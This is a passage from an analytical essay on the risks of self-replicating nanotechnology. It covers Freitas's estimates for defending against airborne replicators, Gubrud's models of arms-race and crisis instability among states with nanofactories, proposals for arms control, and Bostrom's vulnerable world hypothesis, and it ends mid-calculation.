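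Replicators that lived on bare rock would depend on sunlight and so would grow slowly. Freitas calculates that they would need about 2.6 years to match the weight of all living things, even with perfect coverage of the land, and he expects regular soil samples to reveal them. Replicators that ate living matter slowly enough to stay cool would have to outpace the regrowth of plants, which would mean removing somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year. Such an attack would take many years, and people on the ground could see it.

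### The airborne case

The hardest replicator to defend against would be one that floats in the air, takes carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. Enough of them would block out the Sun. Freitas thinks such a machine is possible in theory but would be very difficult to build, because it would have to consist almost entirely of the four elements that air supplies in quantity.

Ultraviolet light would destroy a machine that was too small, and a larger one would take longer to copy. Freitas calculates that a population of the smallest durable machines would multiply by *e* (roughly 2.7) every 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes. This time would be similar whether sunlight or carbon dioxide limited growth, so this case depends less than the others on the 100 MJ figure. If the dust grew from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to drift around the world, it would block 1% of sunlight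 after 1.85 days and reach full opacity after 2.0 days. Freitas defines full opacity as the point when the machines' combined shadow equals the area of the Earth.

Instruments at the time could detect a 1% change in sunlight. The warning would therefore be 2,750 × ln(100) seconds, or about 3.5 hours.

The machines run on sunlight, so at full opacity, when they cover the sky, a new one could collect light only by shading another. The population would grow steadily rather than exponentially, by about 140,000 tonnes a second, which would use up the remaining carbon dioxide in 72 days. Freitas thinks the defenders could then quickly catch up.

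For the clean-up, he proposes non-replicating devices that carry a fine net between them. Each of a million sites, roughly one per town, would launch 88 kilograms of these devices to just above the dust. There they would join into a net around the whole Earth and sink through the air, straining out the replicators in about 24 hours per sweep. The whole fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, against about 370 million tonnes of dust at full opacity, giving the defender an advantage of more than 4,000 to one by weight.

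The defender has far too little time, though, because a sweep takes 24 hours and the warning is only 3.5 hours. The dust grows exponentially, so detecting a much smaller amount adds only hours of warning. Freitas suggests that improved dust monitors might detect it at less than a hundred-millionth of its final mass. Detection at exactly that level would give 14 hours of warning. A 24-hour warning would require detecting about eight grams of dust in the entire atmosphere.

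The sweep could still succeed after the sky had gone dark, provided that it caught everything. Freitas calculates that the nets could in theory hold about 28 times the dust present at full opacity. But any replicators they missed could increase about 44-trillion-fold in 24 hours of unchecked growth. Freitas estimates that at 1% opacity, about a billionth of the replicators would be inside insects' breathing tubes, so he wants insects quarantined or inspected. That billionth alone could restore the full population in about 16 hours.

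He also mentions a faster method, which would pass the whole atmosphere through filters every 15 minutes or so but would need 10,000 times as much net. The dust would have much less time to recover between passes, and the filters could afford to be far less thorough:

| | 24-hour sweep | 15-minute filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the dust during one pass | 44 trillion times | 1.4 times |
| Share each pass must catch to reduce the dust | All but 1 in 44 trillion | About 28% |
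| Weight of the net alone | 4,400 tonnes | 44 million tonnes |

The second method looks far more promising. Defenders could win the airborne case with it, but only if they had the equipment in place before the alarm. A defender who started after the alarm with one kilogram of nanofactory would need about 35 doublings to reach 44 million tonnes. That would take a day and a half at the one-hour copying time estimated for Drexler's design, or three and a half months at the three days in Snodin's definition. In both cases, the sky would be dark well before the defender finished.

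### What the defender has in its favour

In all these cases, the replicators' only task is to multiply. Freitas also considers an attacker who first lets them multiply quietly, then orders them to stop copying themselves and start destroying living things. He thinks a defender with equally good technology has three advantages while the replicators are still multiplying.

Defenders can make huge numbers of devices in advance and place them where they will be needed. These devices also have an efficiency advantage because they only have to hunt, while a replicator has to copy itself and also hide or fight. Freitas calls the defenders' third advantage leverage, meaning that wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less material, energy, time and skill than building it, as when one small missile sinks a large ship.

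He sums up the contest in a simple condition. Defenders can hold a population of replicators steady if

*M*<sub>defenders</sub> ≥ (*t*<sub>destroy</sub> / *t*<sub>copy</sub>) × *M*<sub>replicators</sub>,

where *M* is the total mass on each side, *t*<sub>destroy</sub> is the time a defensive device needs to find and disable one replicator, and *t*<sub>copy</sub> is the time a replicator needs to make a copy. Suppose that the machines on both sides weigh the same, that a replicator copies itself every 100 seconds, and that a defender needs 10 seconds to deal with one. Each defender then destroys ten replicators in the time that one replicator makes a copy, so the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass.

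Freitas expects *t*<sub>destroy</sub> to be much shorter than *t*<sub>copy</sub> in most cases. This seems reasonable for disabling a replicator but less so for finding one. In his plan for guarding the living world, a monitoring device takes 100 seconds to enter and examine a single cell, which is as long as his fastest replicator needs to copy itself. If the device had to check a thousand cells before it found a replicator, the defenders would need a thousand times the replicators' mass. That might be feasible at first, when the replicators weigh very little, but it would soon become impossible as they multiplied. This is a strong reason to act early. The last few replicators could also take the most effort to remove, since they would be the hardest to find.

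Freitas's plan would require about 10<sup>21</sup> monitoring devices to visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. They would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres in total and use 10 gigawatts, about a thousandth of the power humanity was generating at the time. Yearly visits could be enough even against machines that copy themselves in minutes, because the monitors would need to find only one of them to raise the alarm. He calculates that they would detect a milligram of replicators in a large redwood tree in about a tenth of a second.

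Once the replicators stop copying and start to destroy, Freitas concedes that only advance preparation is fully effective. The replicators no longer have to divide their effort, so the defender loses its efficiency advantage. The attacker presumably gains leverage too, because killing a tree is much easier than growing one. A defender who missed the first stage may have to face the whole population at once, with only the defences already in place.

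Deploying a shield against ecophagy is a political problem as much as a technical one. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about self-replicating machines in *Wired* magazine, told Freitas that any such shield looked "outlandishly dangerous" and that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. Freitas (2006) reports the remark in *Molecular Manufacturing* and answers that a world which blocked work on defences would be defenceless if somebody built the weapon. Joy and Freitas could both be right. Devices that can enter every living cell to look for intruders could do a great deal of harm if given different instructions, and Drexler's active shields face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

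### Whether anyone would build one

Defenders would have a much easier task if free-living replicators had no use. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that they have none in manufacturing, because a nanofactory does not have to contain any machine that can copy itself independently. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, added in its announcement of the paper, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), that small self-copying machines would be less efficient and more complicated than a factory.

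Freitas quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix's organisation at the time, on what a free-living replicator would have to do. It would need to move through the environment, keep out chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and the computers to read them, turn random matter into simple ingredients, and build copies from those ingredients. A nanofactory's fabricators do only the last of these, so the organisation saw "absolutely no risk" of an accidental outbreak, which Drexler also ruled out.

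"Absolutely" is too strong for a technology that nobody has built, and the organisation favoured developing it. Freitas is a little more cautious. He thinks an accident is highly unlikely, except perhaps in deliberate experiments with artificial life, such as those using programs that evolve their own designs.

Engineers could make an accident even less likely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes guidelines that the Foresight Institute developed in 1999 and 2000. Their first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. For instance, a machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. Engineers could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would turn it into nonsense. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar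 System* (2025), which deals with much larger machines in space, suggests error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often human cells divide.

These precautions guard against mistakes, but someone who wanted to build a weapon would leave them out. Phoenix and Drexler accept that somebody could build one, "with great difficulty and little incentive". The incentive does look small for an army, since a weapon that consumes all living matter would destroy its owner's side too. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought it slightly more useful for blackmail, and worried about irresponsible hobbyists of the kind who release computer viruses. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), an astronomy paper, takes the pessimistic view that not all civilisations in the galaxy are prudent, and considers what a planet destroyed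 by replicators would look like through a telescope.

Besides infrared satellites, Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves, except for computer simulations. He also wanted a long-term research programme on countermeasures, including ways to tell friendly devices from hostile ones and, eventually, direct sampling of land, sea and air. In 2006 he extended the idea to graded regulation. Governments would ban the most dangerous systems and regulate the safer ones lightly, much as they regulate plastic explosives more strictly than highway flares. Phoenix and Drexler agree that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

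A ban of this sort would barely affect honest manufacturers if Phoenix and Drexler are right about factories. The research programme, however, has made little progress. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2003 calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defensive technologies. The version that became law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to make materials and devices.

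### NanoShield and the temperature problem

In 2006 the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, proposed a defence called NanoShield, written by Freitas and Michael Vassar. Its components include curtains of "utility fog" (swarms of tiny linked robots) and laser platforms in orbit. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), the foundation's spokesman acknowledged that nobody would be paying for those in the near future. The fund aimed to pay for one theoretical study, for which Freitas had budgeted $30,000. NanoShield remains on the foundation's list of current programmes, as version 0.90.2.13.

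*A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk* outlines a study to test whether heat might prevent the most-discussed kind of replicator from working at all. Freitas reports that the reactions for building diamond molecule by molecule look extremely reliable at about −193°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, several critical steps seem to have competing reactions that would put atoms in the wrong place. Such a mistake cannot be undone and ruins everything built on top of it.

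To have an even chance of copying itself perfectly, a replicator of 70 million atoms could misplace no more than about one atom in 100 million. A factory can keep its working parts cold, check for errors at each step and run many production lines, so one failure hardly matters. A microscopic machine outdoors has no room for any of this. If the reactions are too unreliable at ordinary temperatures, diamond replicators could not multiply outdoors, and defenders would have much less to fear from them.

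The evidence was preliminary and concerned only diamond. Bacteria copy themselves at room temperature using a different chemistry, so a replicator made of softer materials might avoid the problem, although it would lose some of the toughness that makes diamond machines frightening.

Even a strong result would not protect against weapons that do not replicate. Freitas points out that refrigerated nanofactories would still work, and that medical nanorobots would function at body temperature because they would not have to build themselves. Hostile devices that leave the factory complete would work for the same reason. They would not have to gather carbon, wait for sulphur or give off the heat of copying, and they would have no growth period in which a defender could catch them. Most of the protection Freitas calculates comes from the needs of a growing population, so these weapons are likely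 to be harder to stop, at least for a defence built around early detection.

### Limits of the calculations

Freitas's firmest results concern the physical limits on an attacker. Any replicator must give off heat and obtain carbon, and he can bound both fairly well. His figures for the defence are less certain because they assume the devices would work as intended. Nobody has built a net that spans the Earth or a machine that can tell a replicator from a grain of pollen, and we can't work out how often the net would fail from its drag and fibre strength. Freitas lists some of the complications himself, including bacteria, spores, dust and about 300 billion birds.

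He also assumes that the two sides have equally good technology. This may be the most important assumption in the paper, and no calculation can support it, because it depends on who builds what first. A defender with only satellites could watch an attacker's replicators spread but could not stop them. Physical calculations also can't show whether governments would agree to keep 88 kilograms of defensive machinery in every town for decades against a danger that might never come, or whether they would trust whoever controlled it.

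The choice of threat is also a limitation. In the discussion that followed the paper, one participant expected machines that fight at the nanoscale to arrive relatively late, after nanotechnology had already changed warfare through products such as jet fighters built from diamond-like materials. Phoenix and Drexler similarly thought that other weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding, and that the danger was best studied in the context of military competition and arms control.

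## Models of conflict: would states armed with nanotechnology be stable?

Drexler's case for the defender assumed that one side was far ahead, and he admitted that it hardly applied to two equal states. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, thought the world would probably end up with equal states. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that such rivals could not keep a stable armed peace once they had self-copying factories.

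Gubrud expected equality between rivals because the earlier a country tries to get the technology, the more steeply the cost rises. A country that spent a fortune to get there first would gain a few years at most, and its rivals could follow more cheaply. In those years it would have to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors down. Gubrud doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear power, or to start an unprovoked war against a big country that had no nuclear weapons left. He also mocked military planners who imagine future weapons only in the hands of their own side. He wrote that the American victory over Iraq in 1991 was no guide to a war between equals.

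He argues that an arms race is unstable if a state gains a significant advantage by building faster than its rival, and that a crisis is unstable if a state gains one by moving first, whether by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking. These claims are easy to confuse.

### What a head start is worth

Gubrud supposes that mature self-copying machinery might double in as little as fifteen minutes. A state that falls one generation behind would then be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If the head start is *L* and the doubling time is *T*, the leader has 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times as much machinery as an otherwise equal rival. With fifteen-minute doubling, a one-hour lead gives it 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, times as much. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might guarantee the success of a surprise attack.

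The head start needed depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Advantage in numbers | Doubling in 15 minutes | Doubling in 1 hour | Doubling in 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 days |
| 16 to 1 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 days |
| 100 to 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20 days |

The speed at which the machinery copies itself matters only relative to the time a government needs to detect a build-up and decide how to respond. Drexler's nanofactory is estimated to copy itself in one hour, and the threshold in Snodin's definition is three days. If a rival's strength doubles every three days, a government has six days before the rival is four times as strong, which is long enough to notice, debate and respond. If it doubles every fifteen minutes, the government has only half an hour.

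Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy intelligence officer, expected a build-up to take weeks or months in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, but still thought rapid arms races could break out repeatedly around the world. His estimate of the build-up time fits the right-hand column much better than the left.

Gubrud says the danger will be greatest when the technology first emerges, but this fits poorly with his claim that early systems would be slower, would use more energy and might need special facilities such as vats of fluid. A race lasting hours would therefore come later. The early danger would have to come from other things he mentions, such as secret and untested weapons, sudden breakthroughs, and governments that cannot tell how strong their rivals are.

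### Where energy stops the doubling

Gubrud knew that doubling must end when matter or energy runs short, and thought a race might reach this limit within a few hours. He understates how much the limit matters. Forty doublings in ten hours would turn one kilogram of machinery into 10<sup>12</sup> kilograms, or a billion tonnes. At 100 MJ per kilogram, the figure Freitas took from *Nanosystems*, this would require 10<sup>20</sup> joules, roughly a sixth of the energy the world uses in a year. Half of it would be needed in the last fifteen minutes, at a rate of about 5.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. No state could supply that much power, which is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

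Suppose instead that each of two rivals can devote a terawatt (10<sup>12</sup> watts) to its build-up, about twice the average output of all American power stations. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a terawatt makes ten tonnes of machinery a second. Once a state has 9,000 tonnes, it needs the whole terawatt to double in fifteen minutes. After that it can add only a fixed 36,000 tonnes an hour. If one state starts an hour before the other, the race goes like this:

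| Time after the leader's doubling stalls | Leader (tonnes) | Follower (tonnes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 560 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 45,000 | 9,000 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 81,000 | 45,000 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 25 hours | 909,000 | 873,000 | 1.04 to 1 |

The leader's margin nearly disappears within a day. More efficient machinery would postpone this. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, Drexler's most optimistic figure, the doubling would not stall until each side had nine million tonnes. The factories could also build solar collectors to raise the limit. But limited energy still seems likely to make a short head start much less valuable than the simple doubling rule suggests, provided the follower survives the first few hours.

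An energy limit could make a crisis between unequal states worse. Suppose the state that starts an hour late has three terawatts while the early starter has one. The late starter would overtake it about two hours after the early starter's doubling stalled. The early starter could work this out in advance, and would have two hours to use its advantage before losing it. Gubrud describes much the same danger without the numbers. A weaker state might begin building in secret and then feel compelled to strike once its enemy found out. Or a long-established power might see a competitor catching up quickly and attack it first.

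Existing weapons would also reduce the value of a head start. If each side already had 100,000 tonnes of comparable hardware, an extra hour of production at the energy limit would give the leader only a 1.36 to 1 advantage. This complicates disarmament, because a small head start matters most when both sides have very little hardware. Gubrud recognised this problem and thought it might be impossible to keep an armed peace at low levels of armament without very strong controls and highly intrusive inspections.

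### Forces mixed together at sea and in orbit

Gubrud's argument about crises applies even if neither side has a head start. Retaliation depends on missile submarines, and he expects huge numbers of miniature sensors to make the submarines impossible to hide in waters that both sides can enter. Both sides would then fill the sea with small armed machines, each with enemies close by.

A state could send its machines an encrypted order to attack everywhere at the same moment. The victim could program its machines to strike back automatically, but a warning cannot travel faster than light, and relaying it would add further delay. The more machines there are, the closer each one is to the nearest enemy machine, and the less time a strike takes.

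The distances could become very short. Drexler and Pamlin (2013) say in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* that one gram is ample for a complex mobile device. At one terawatt, a little over a day's production would yield a million tonnes, or 10<sup>12</sup> such devices. If they were spread evenly through the oceans, there would be one for every cube of water 110 metres across. Gubrud thinks near-Earth orbit would be even more dangerous, because weapons there could strike at or near the speed of light. Warning time would also be short along land borders, but it would not shrink towards zero as the forces grew, because a missile would still have to cross the country to reach targets inland.

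Even at close range, striking first gives a large advantage only if the attacks are reliable. Suppose that each side has 100 machines, that each machine can attack one enemy once, and that the victim's survivors shoot back with the same success rate. If 90% of attacks succeed, the victim's 10 remaining machines destroy 9 of the attacker's, leaving the attacker with 91 against 10. If only 20% succeed, the attacker ends with 84 against 80, which is almost no advantage. Gubrud gives good reasons to expect a strike to be sudden but says less about why it should be reliable. He even notes that small, numerous devices would be better at surviving.

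It is also unclear how much such a battle would decide. A one-gram machine can't carry much or travel fast, so a swarm that cleared the sea of other swarms might still do little damage to a city. Gubrud considers whether commanders would fight only in the contested zones and leave each other's populations alone. He thinks war would more likely "find a way to start itself" in so large and tense a confrontation, which is a judgement more about people than about machines.

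### Why cheap defence would not be enough

Either kind of instability could exist even if defence required far less material than attack. Suppose a state can cancel a hundred tonnes of attacking weapons with one tonne of defences. An attacker that starts from the same point overcomes this advantage once it is 6.6 doublings ahead, which takes an hour and forty minutes with the fastest machinery and about 20 days with the slowest (see the first table). If one tonne of defences could cancel a thousand tonnes of weapons, the attacker would need only another 3.3 doublings. An advantage in defence would therefore give a government time to respond, but states would still gain by building faster.

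In a crisis, a good shield at home does not protect satellites and ships elsewhere, and it may make striking first more attractive. Suppose a country faces 1,000 missiles and its shield stops 95% of them. If the enemy fires them all, 50 get through. If the country first destroys 900 of them on the ground, only five get through, which looks bearable. Without the shield, the same first strike would reduce the number of hits from 1,000 to 100. Either would be a catastrophe, so striking first would be pointless.

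One kind of instability can also persist while the other weakens, as in the Cold War. Gubrud takes the thirteen years from the first Soviet atomic bomb to the Cuban missile crisis as a warning of what to expect. When long-range missiles arrived at the end of the 1950s, planners had to assume that an attack might destroy their bombers and missiles with only minutes of warning. In the thirty years after Cuba, both sides built many more missiles, but hardly anyone still believed in a meaningful victory. Although the arms race continued, the incentive to strike first weakened, largely because enough weapons could survive to retaliate.

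### What would happen to nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons might make all this irrelevant, because a government that expected to lose its cities would not attack, however many small machines it had. Gubrud accepts that nuclear weapons would keep deterring attacks for a long time, but thinks that advanced nanotechnology could weaken this deterrent in several ways.

One is shelter. Cheap machinery could, perhaps within days, dig deep tunnels for a whole population and build the transport to empty the cities in a few hours. Building these would alarm a nuclear rival, as any defence of cities does. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to build them at any time, and the nuclear powers might then be unable to resist doing the same.

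Gubrud expects large numbers of small, capable interceptors to wear down a limited attack, even though designers can set a warhead to explode when it is intercepted and blast a hole in the defence.

He also worries about sabotage. Tiny devices might enter a country unnoticed and disable its weapons at an appointed time. States have traditionally tolerated spying, but a government that discovered such devices could not tell whether they were there to spy or to disarm it, and it might get no further warning.

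Gubrud points out that these measures would work best against a nuclear power that did nothing in response. A nuclear power could instead hide its weapons better, design new ways to deliver them, or build more. By his count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945. He thought that China or India could reach tens of thousands within about a decade using conventional technology, and that the United States could reach hundreds of thousands. He could easily imagine nanotechnology raising warhead counts into the millions. Nanoscale machines might also be especially vulnerable to radiation.

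Shelters and interceptors could perversely lead states to build more warheads, because a shield that stops a fixed share of them lets more through as the attack grows. Larger arsenals would therefore restore much of the threat. A build-up to millions of warheads seems less likely, at least quickly, because a nanofactory can rearrange atoms but cannot turn carbon into uranium, so a state would still have to mine and process nuclear material. Even a much smaller build-up would leave deterrence in place, with far more destruction if it failed. Gubrud calls this a new "balance of terror" that might still be unstable.

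Gubrud's forecast depends on the most advanced form of the technology. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the German physicist Altmann (2005) studied mostly ordinary military nanotechnology, such as smaller computers, lighter materials and miniature robots. He expected no marked change in nuclear weapons and was more worried by small battlefield sensors and armed autonomous machines. But in the abstract of one of his lectures, he treats universal assemblers and self-replicating robots separately and says they would bring much higher dangers, mainly through a race in autonomous military production and pressure for pre-emptive attack. This is close to Gubrud's view.

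### Would there be an arms race?

Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute are more hopeful in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018). They point out that of some 200 countries, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. States also constantly improve their weapons, usually without going to war. An arms race with APM might therefore never happen, or might happen without ending in war.

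This is a fair objection to the idea that the technology makes a race inevitable. But two out of 200 is the wrong comparison for Gubrud's argument, which is about well-armed rivals. Most of the 200 countries had neither the means nor the reason to race, while the two strongest rivals of the period did race. Nuclear weapons were also slow and expensive to make. Gubrud expects a race because of factories that double in minutes or days, which Umbrello and Baum's assessment of military risks does not address.

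Umbrello and Baum also expect states to use APM mainly for precise weapons with low explosive power, because most states have been moving towards these weapons, which achieve military aims with less killing. Conventional precision weapons are expensive. If APM made them cheaper, Russia and the United States might give up their nuclear weapons, and other states might follow. Conventional arsenals could deter attack without risking nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that smoke from burning cities might cause. Umbrello and Baum think this benefit could be as large as that of using APM to deal with climate change.

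The same weapons could have the opposite effect. A missile accurate enough to replace a nuclear warhead may also be accurate enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles on the ground. A state that feared this would want more nuclear weapons, as Gubrud predicts, or want to use them sooner. Cheap precision weapons would help disarmament only if both sides' deterrents could survive them or both sides had already agreed to cut their forces.

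Precise weapons are also more tempting to use. Umbrello and Baum concede this, but reply that it is true of all precision weapons and that war would at least be less destructive if deterrence failed. Drexler and Pamlin similarly worry that non-lethal weapons could become practical enough to make aggression more tempting. Having more small wars but fewer catastrophic ones might be an improvement, unless the small wars escalated.

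Umbrello and Baum tentatively expect the military effects to be beneficial, though they say the gain from nuclear disarmament and the harm from rogue actors may cancel out. They give more weight to rogue states and terrorists than to a race between great powers.

### Cooperation before the race begins

Drexler and Pamlin accept much of Gubrud's diagnosis. They say that competitive, secret development would create "large and incalculable" risks, and they compare APM with nuclear weapons to explain why:

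| | Nuclear weapons | APM and its products |
|---|---|---|
| **Facilities** | Large and specialised | Common, on the scale of a laboratory |
| **Judging a rival's forces** | Possible, and changes are slow | Their kind and number may be unknown, and changes can be rapid |
| **Recognising an attack** | Use is unmistakably hostile | The products are part of ordinary civil and military life |
| **Checking an agreement** | Inspectors visit nuclear sites | Many fields of research have to be open to view |

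Fear of a rival's future nuclear weapons has led states to attack pre-emptively. Drexler and Pamlin expect APM to create the same motive, because governments that could not see what others were doing would plan for the worst.

Their remedy is for scientists from many countries to develop the technology together, down to the level of individual laboratories. Governments would then know how far everyone had got, and the openness would make later agreements easier to check. This is a large change from Drexler's earlier view that the leading democracies should keep the details secret. Joint development would deal well with surprise while the technology was being developed, but would do less about what happened afterwards, since a state that had learned to build nanofactories with its partners could still use them to make weapons at home.

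They also think nanotechnology would remove some of the reasons for war. With cheap solar power and factories that used common elements instead of scarce ones, countries would have less need to fight over oil and metal. Petersen and Egan, in *Small Security* (2002), a paper for the US National Defense University, quote Gubrud's warning at length, but they similarly argue that the military could help prevent conflict, and should use the technology to provide energy, food and clean water in places where poverty causes instability.

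Gubrud expects the economic effects to be much less peaceful. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, trade would shrink, and with it countries' shared interest in order. Many people might lose their jobs. States would also be able to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space for the first time, and might quarrel over who owned them. Vandermolen shares the worry about trade. Both sides may be right, because countries that no longer fight over oil could still come into conflict over new resources such as orbits.

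### Limits on production, and how to check them

Gubrud is most frightened by the quantity of weapons that factories could produce, so he wants states to promise not to make weapons in bulk or prepare plants to do so, and to let treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. He does not propose a complete ban on nanotechnology in weapons, which he admits people can easily dismiss as unverifiable. It is much easier to see that a country hasn't built a million tonnes of weapons than to prove that it has no nanofactory.

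The weakness of this plan is that civilian nanofactories could switch to making weapons. A country with 100,000 tonnes of nanofactories making houses and cars could produce 100,000 tonnes of weapons in one doubling time. If that is three days, inspectors could raise the alarm and other states could respond. If it is fifteen minutes, the plan gives almost no protection unless inspectors also control the factories' power, their raw materials or the designs they accept.

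Vandermolen favours controlling the factories themselves. An international organisation would develop a sealed nanofactory before anyone else and give copies to countries around the world. Each copy would be designed not to make certain things, and to destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. Most governments would then have less reason to develop their own. He considers making the factories depend on a special additive, so that the suppliers could cut off anyone who misbehaved, but that might make the raw material as valuable as oil and defeat the purpose of sharing the technology. He also expects some groups to hide their own projects, and every hacker to attack the sealed factories.

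He rejects the two simpler policies. He says leaving the matter to the market would be like giving every country a nuclear reactor and assuming none would build a bomb. Like Drexler, he thinks inspectors could not enforce a ban, and he adds that the countries that obeyed it would have no defence against one that cheated. In a note, he allows that rapid arms races might stabilise some conflicts if both sides built only conventional weapons and had matching stockpiles, but he calls it naive to depend on this.

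Altmann recommends banning, among other measures, nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, sensors smaller than several centimetres, and weapons in space. He proposed these limits for ordinary nanotechnology, but they would also directly affect Gubrud's mixed forces. If the smallest legal machine weighed ten kilograms instead of one gram, a million tonnes of them would give one machine for every cube of ocean about 2.4 kilometres across, rather than one for every cube 110 metres across. Surprise attacks would take longer, and the machines would be easier to count. Altmann thinks that in the long run, preventing misuse will require very intense inspections and international criminal law.

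Gubrud also wants a treaty banning weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons that target objects in space, and an early agreement on who owns the resources of the sea and space. He calls for complete nuclear disarmament too, even though he thinks nuclear weapons might steady a confrontation. His reason was that the major powers had few serious quarrels in 1997, which is harder to say now. He sees no way to avoid war except an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". He expects weaker arrangements to collapse as soon as states threaten one another, so he thinks states should agree on controls while they are at peace.

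### Which premises decide the disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on how quickly the factories double compared with how quickly governments can detect a build-up and respond. If doubling takes fifteen minutes and energy is plentiful, Gubrud's claim about arms races is hard to dispute. If it takes days, or if energy runs short early, a state that starts late can usually catch up, and Umbrello and Baum's confidence looks much more reasonable. The first factories will probably be slow, so Gubrud's claim is weakest for the early period, which is the one that worries Gubrud most.

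His claim about crises rests on different premises: each side's forces are within reach of the other's, a surprise attack would destroy most of them, and too few weapons would survive elsewhere to punish the attacker. Slow factories would not prevent these conditions, because states could reach the same position over several years. Cheap defence would not prevent them either, unless it protected the weapons kept for retaliation. A few hundred nuclear warheads that nobody could find or disable would do more to keep such a crisis calm than interceptors that cost far less than the weapons they stop.

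Gubrud's remaining premise is that states will keep arming against each other. Umbrello and Baum reply that most states, most of the time, are not in arms races. Drexler and Pamlin think that governments can be brought to cooperate before they know who is ahead. Vandermolen gives a reason to hurry: once several countries have developed the technology, the leading one will be less willing to accept limits that would end its lead.

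## Scenario analysis: what if small groups could make powerful weapons?

Treaties and the threat of retaliation can restrain a government because it has cities and people to lose. They do much less to restrain a few people who want to cause destruction and don't mind dying. Such people have found it hard to kill millions, largely because the most powerful weapons require rare materials, large plants and many skilled workers. Cheap general-purpose factories could remove some of those obstacles.

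### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could put it back. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

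He blames three features of today's world. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. No institution reliably solves the most serious problems between states. People's motives vary so much that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists not to publish, but persuading them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, people would have tried to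 guess the reason. It could have confiscated all the glass, but broken pieces would have lain around for years. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and that the world was lucky that bombs turned out to be difficult to make.

He calls this a type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one attack does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five people could release a disease that killed billions.

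He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Why general-purpose factories are a candidate

Bostrom mentions atomically precise manufacturing only as a technology that might give states a reason to strike first. Snodin, in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, thinks it could plausibly also create a type-1 vulnerability if society failed to regulate it. The same machine could make toys and weapons, so owning one would reveal nothing about the owner's plans.

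A nanofactory would also take less skill to use, because much of the skill would be in the design file, which is easy to copy. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) describes how this happens with computer attacks. The Stuxnet virus was among the most sophisticated ever written, but after other people worked out how it functioned, attackers who could never have written it began to reuse it. AI could reduce the skill needed even further.

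Small groups would still face some obstacles. The Foresight Institute fears that desktop factories could make it easy to enrich uranium, but attackers would still have to obtain the uranium. They would also have to deliver their weapons without getting caught. Bostrom points out that one person would struggle to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities, even if a single bomb were fairly easy to make. He worries more that hundreds of people would each attack one city.

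### How wide access defeats a good defence

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups can make a weapon of mass destruction, that each has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack in any year, and that defences stop 99% of attempts. The chance that a given group succeeds in a given year is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.99999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1%. Over 50 years, it is 1 − 0.99999<sup>50,000</sup>, or about 39%.

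If more groups gain access and nothing else changes, the risk rises quickly:

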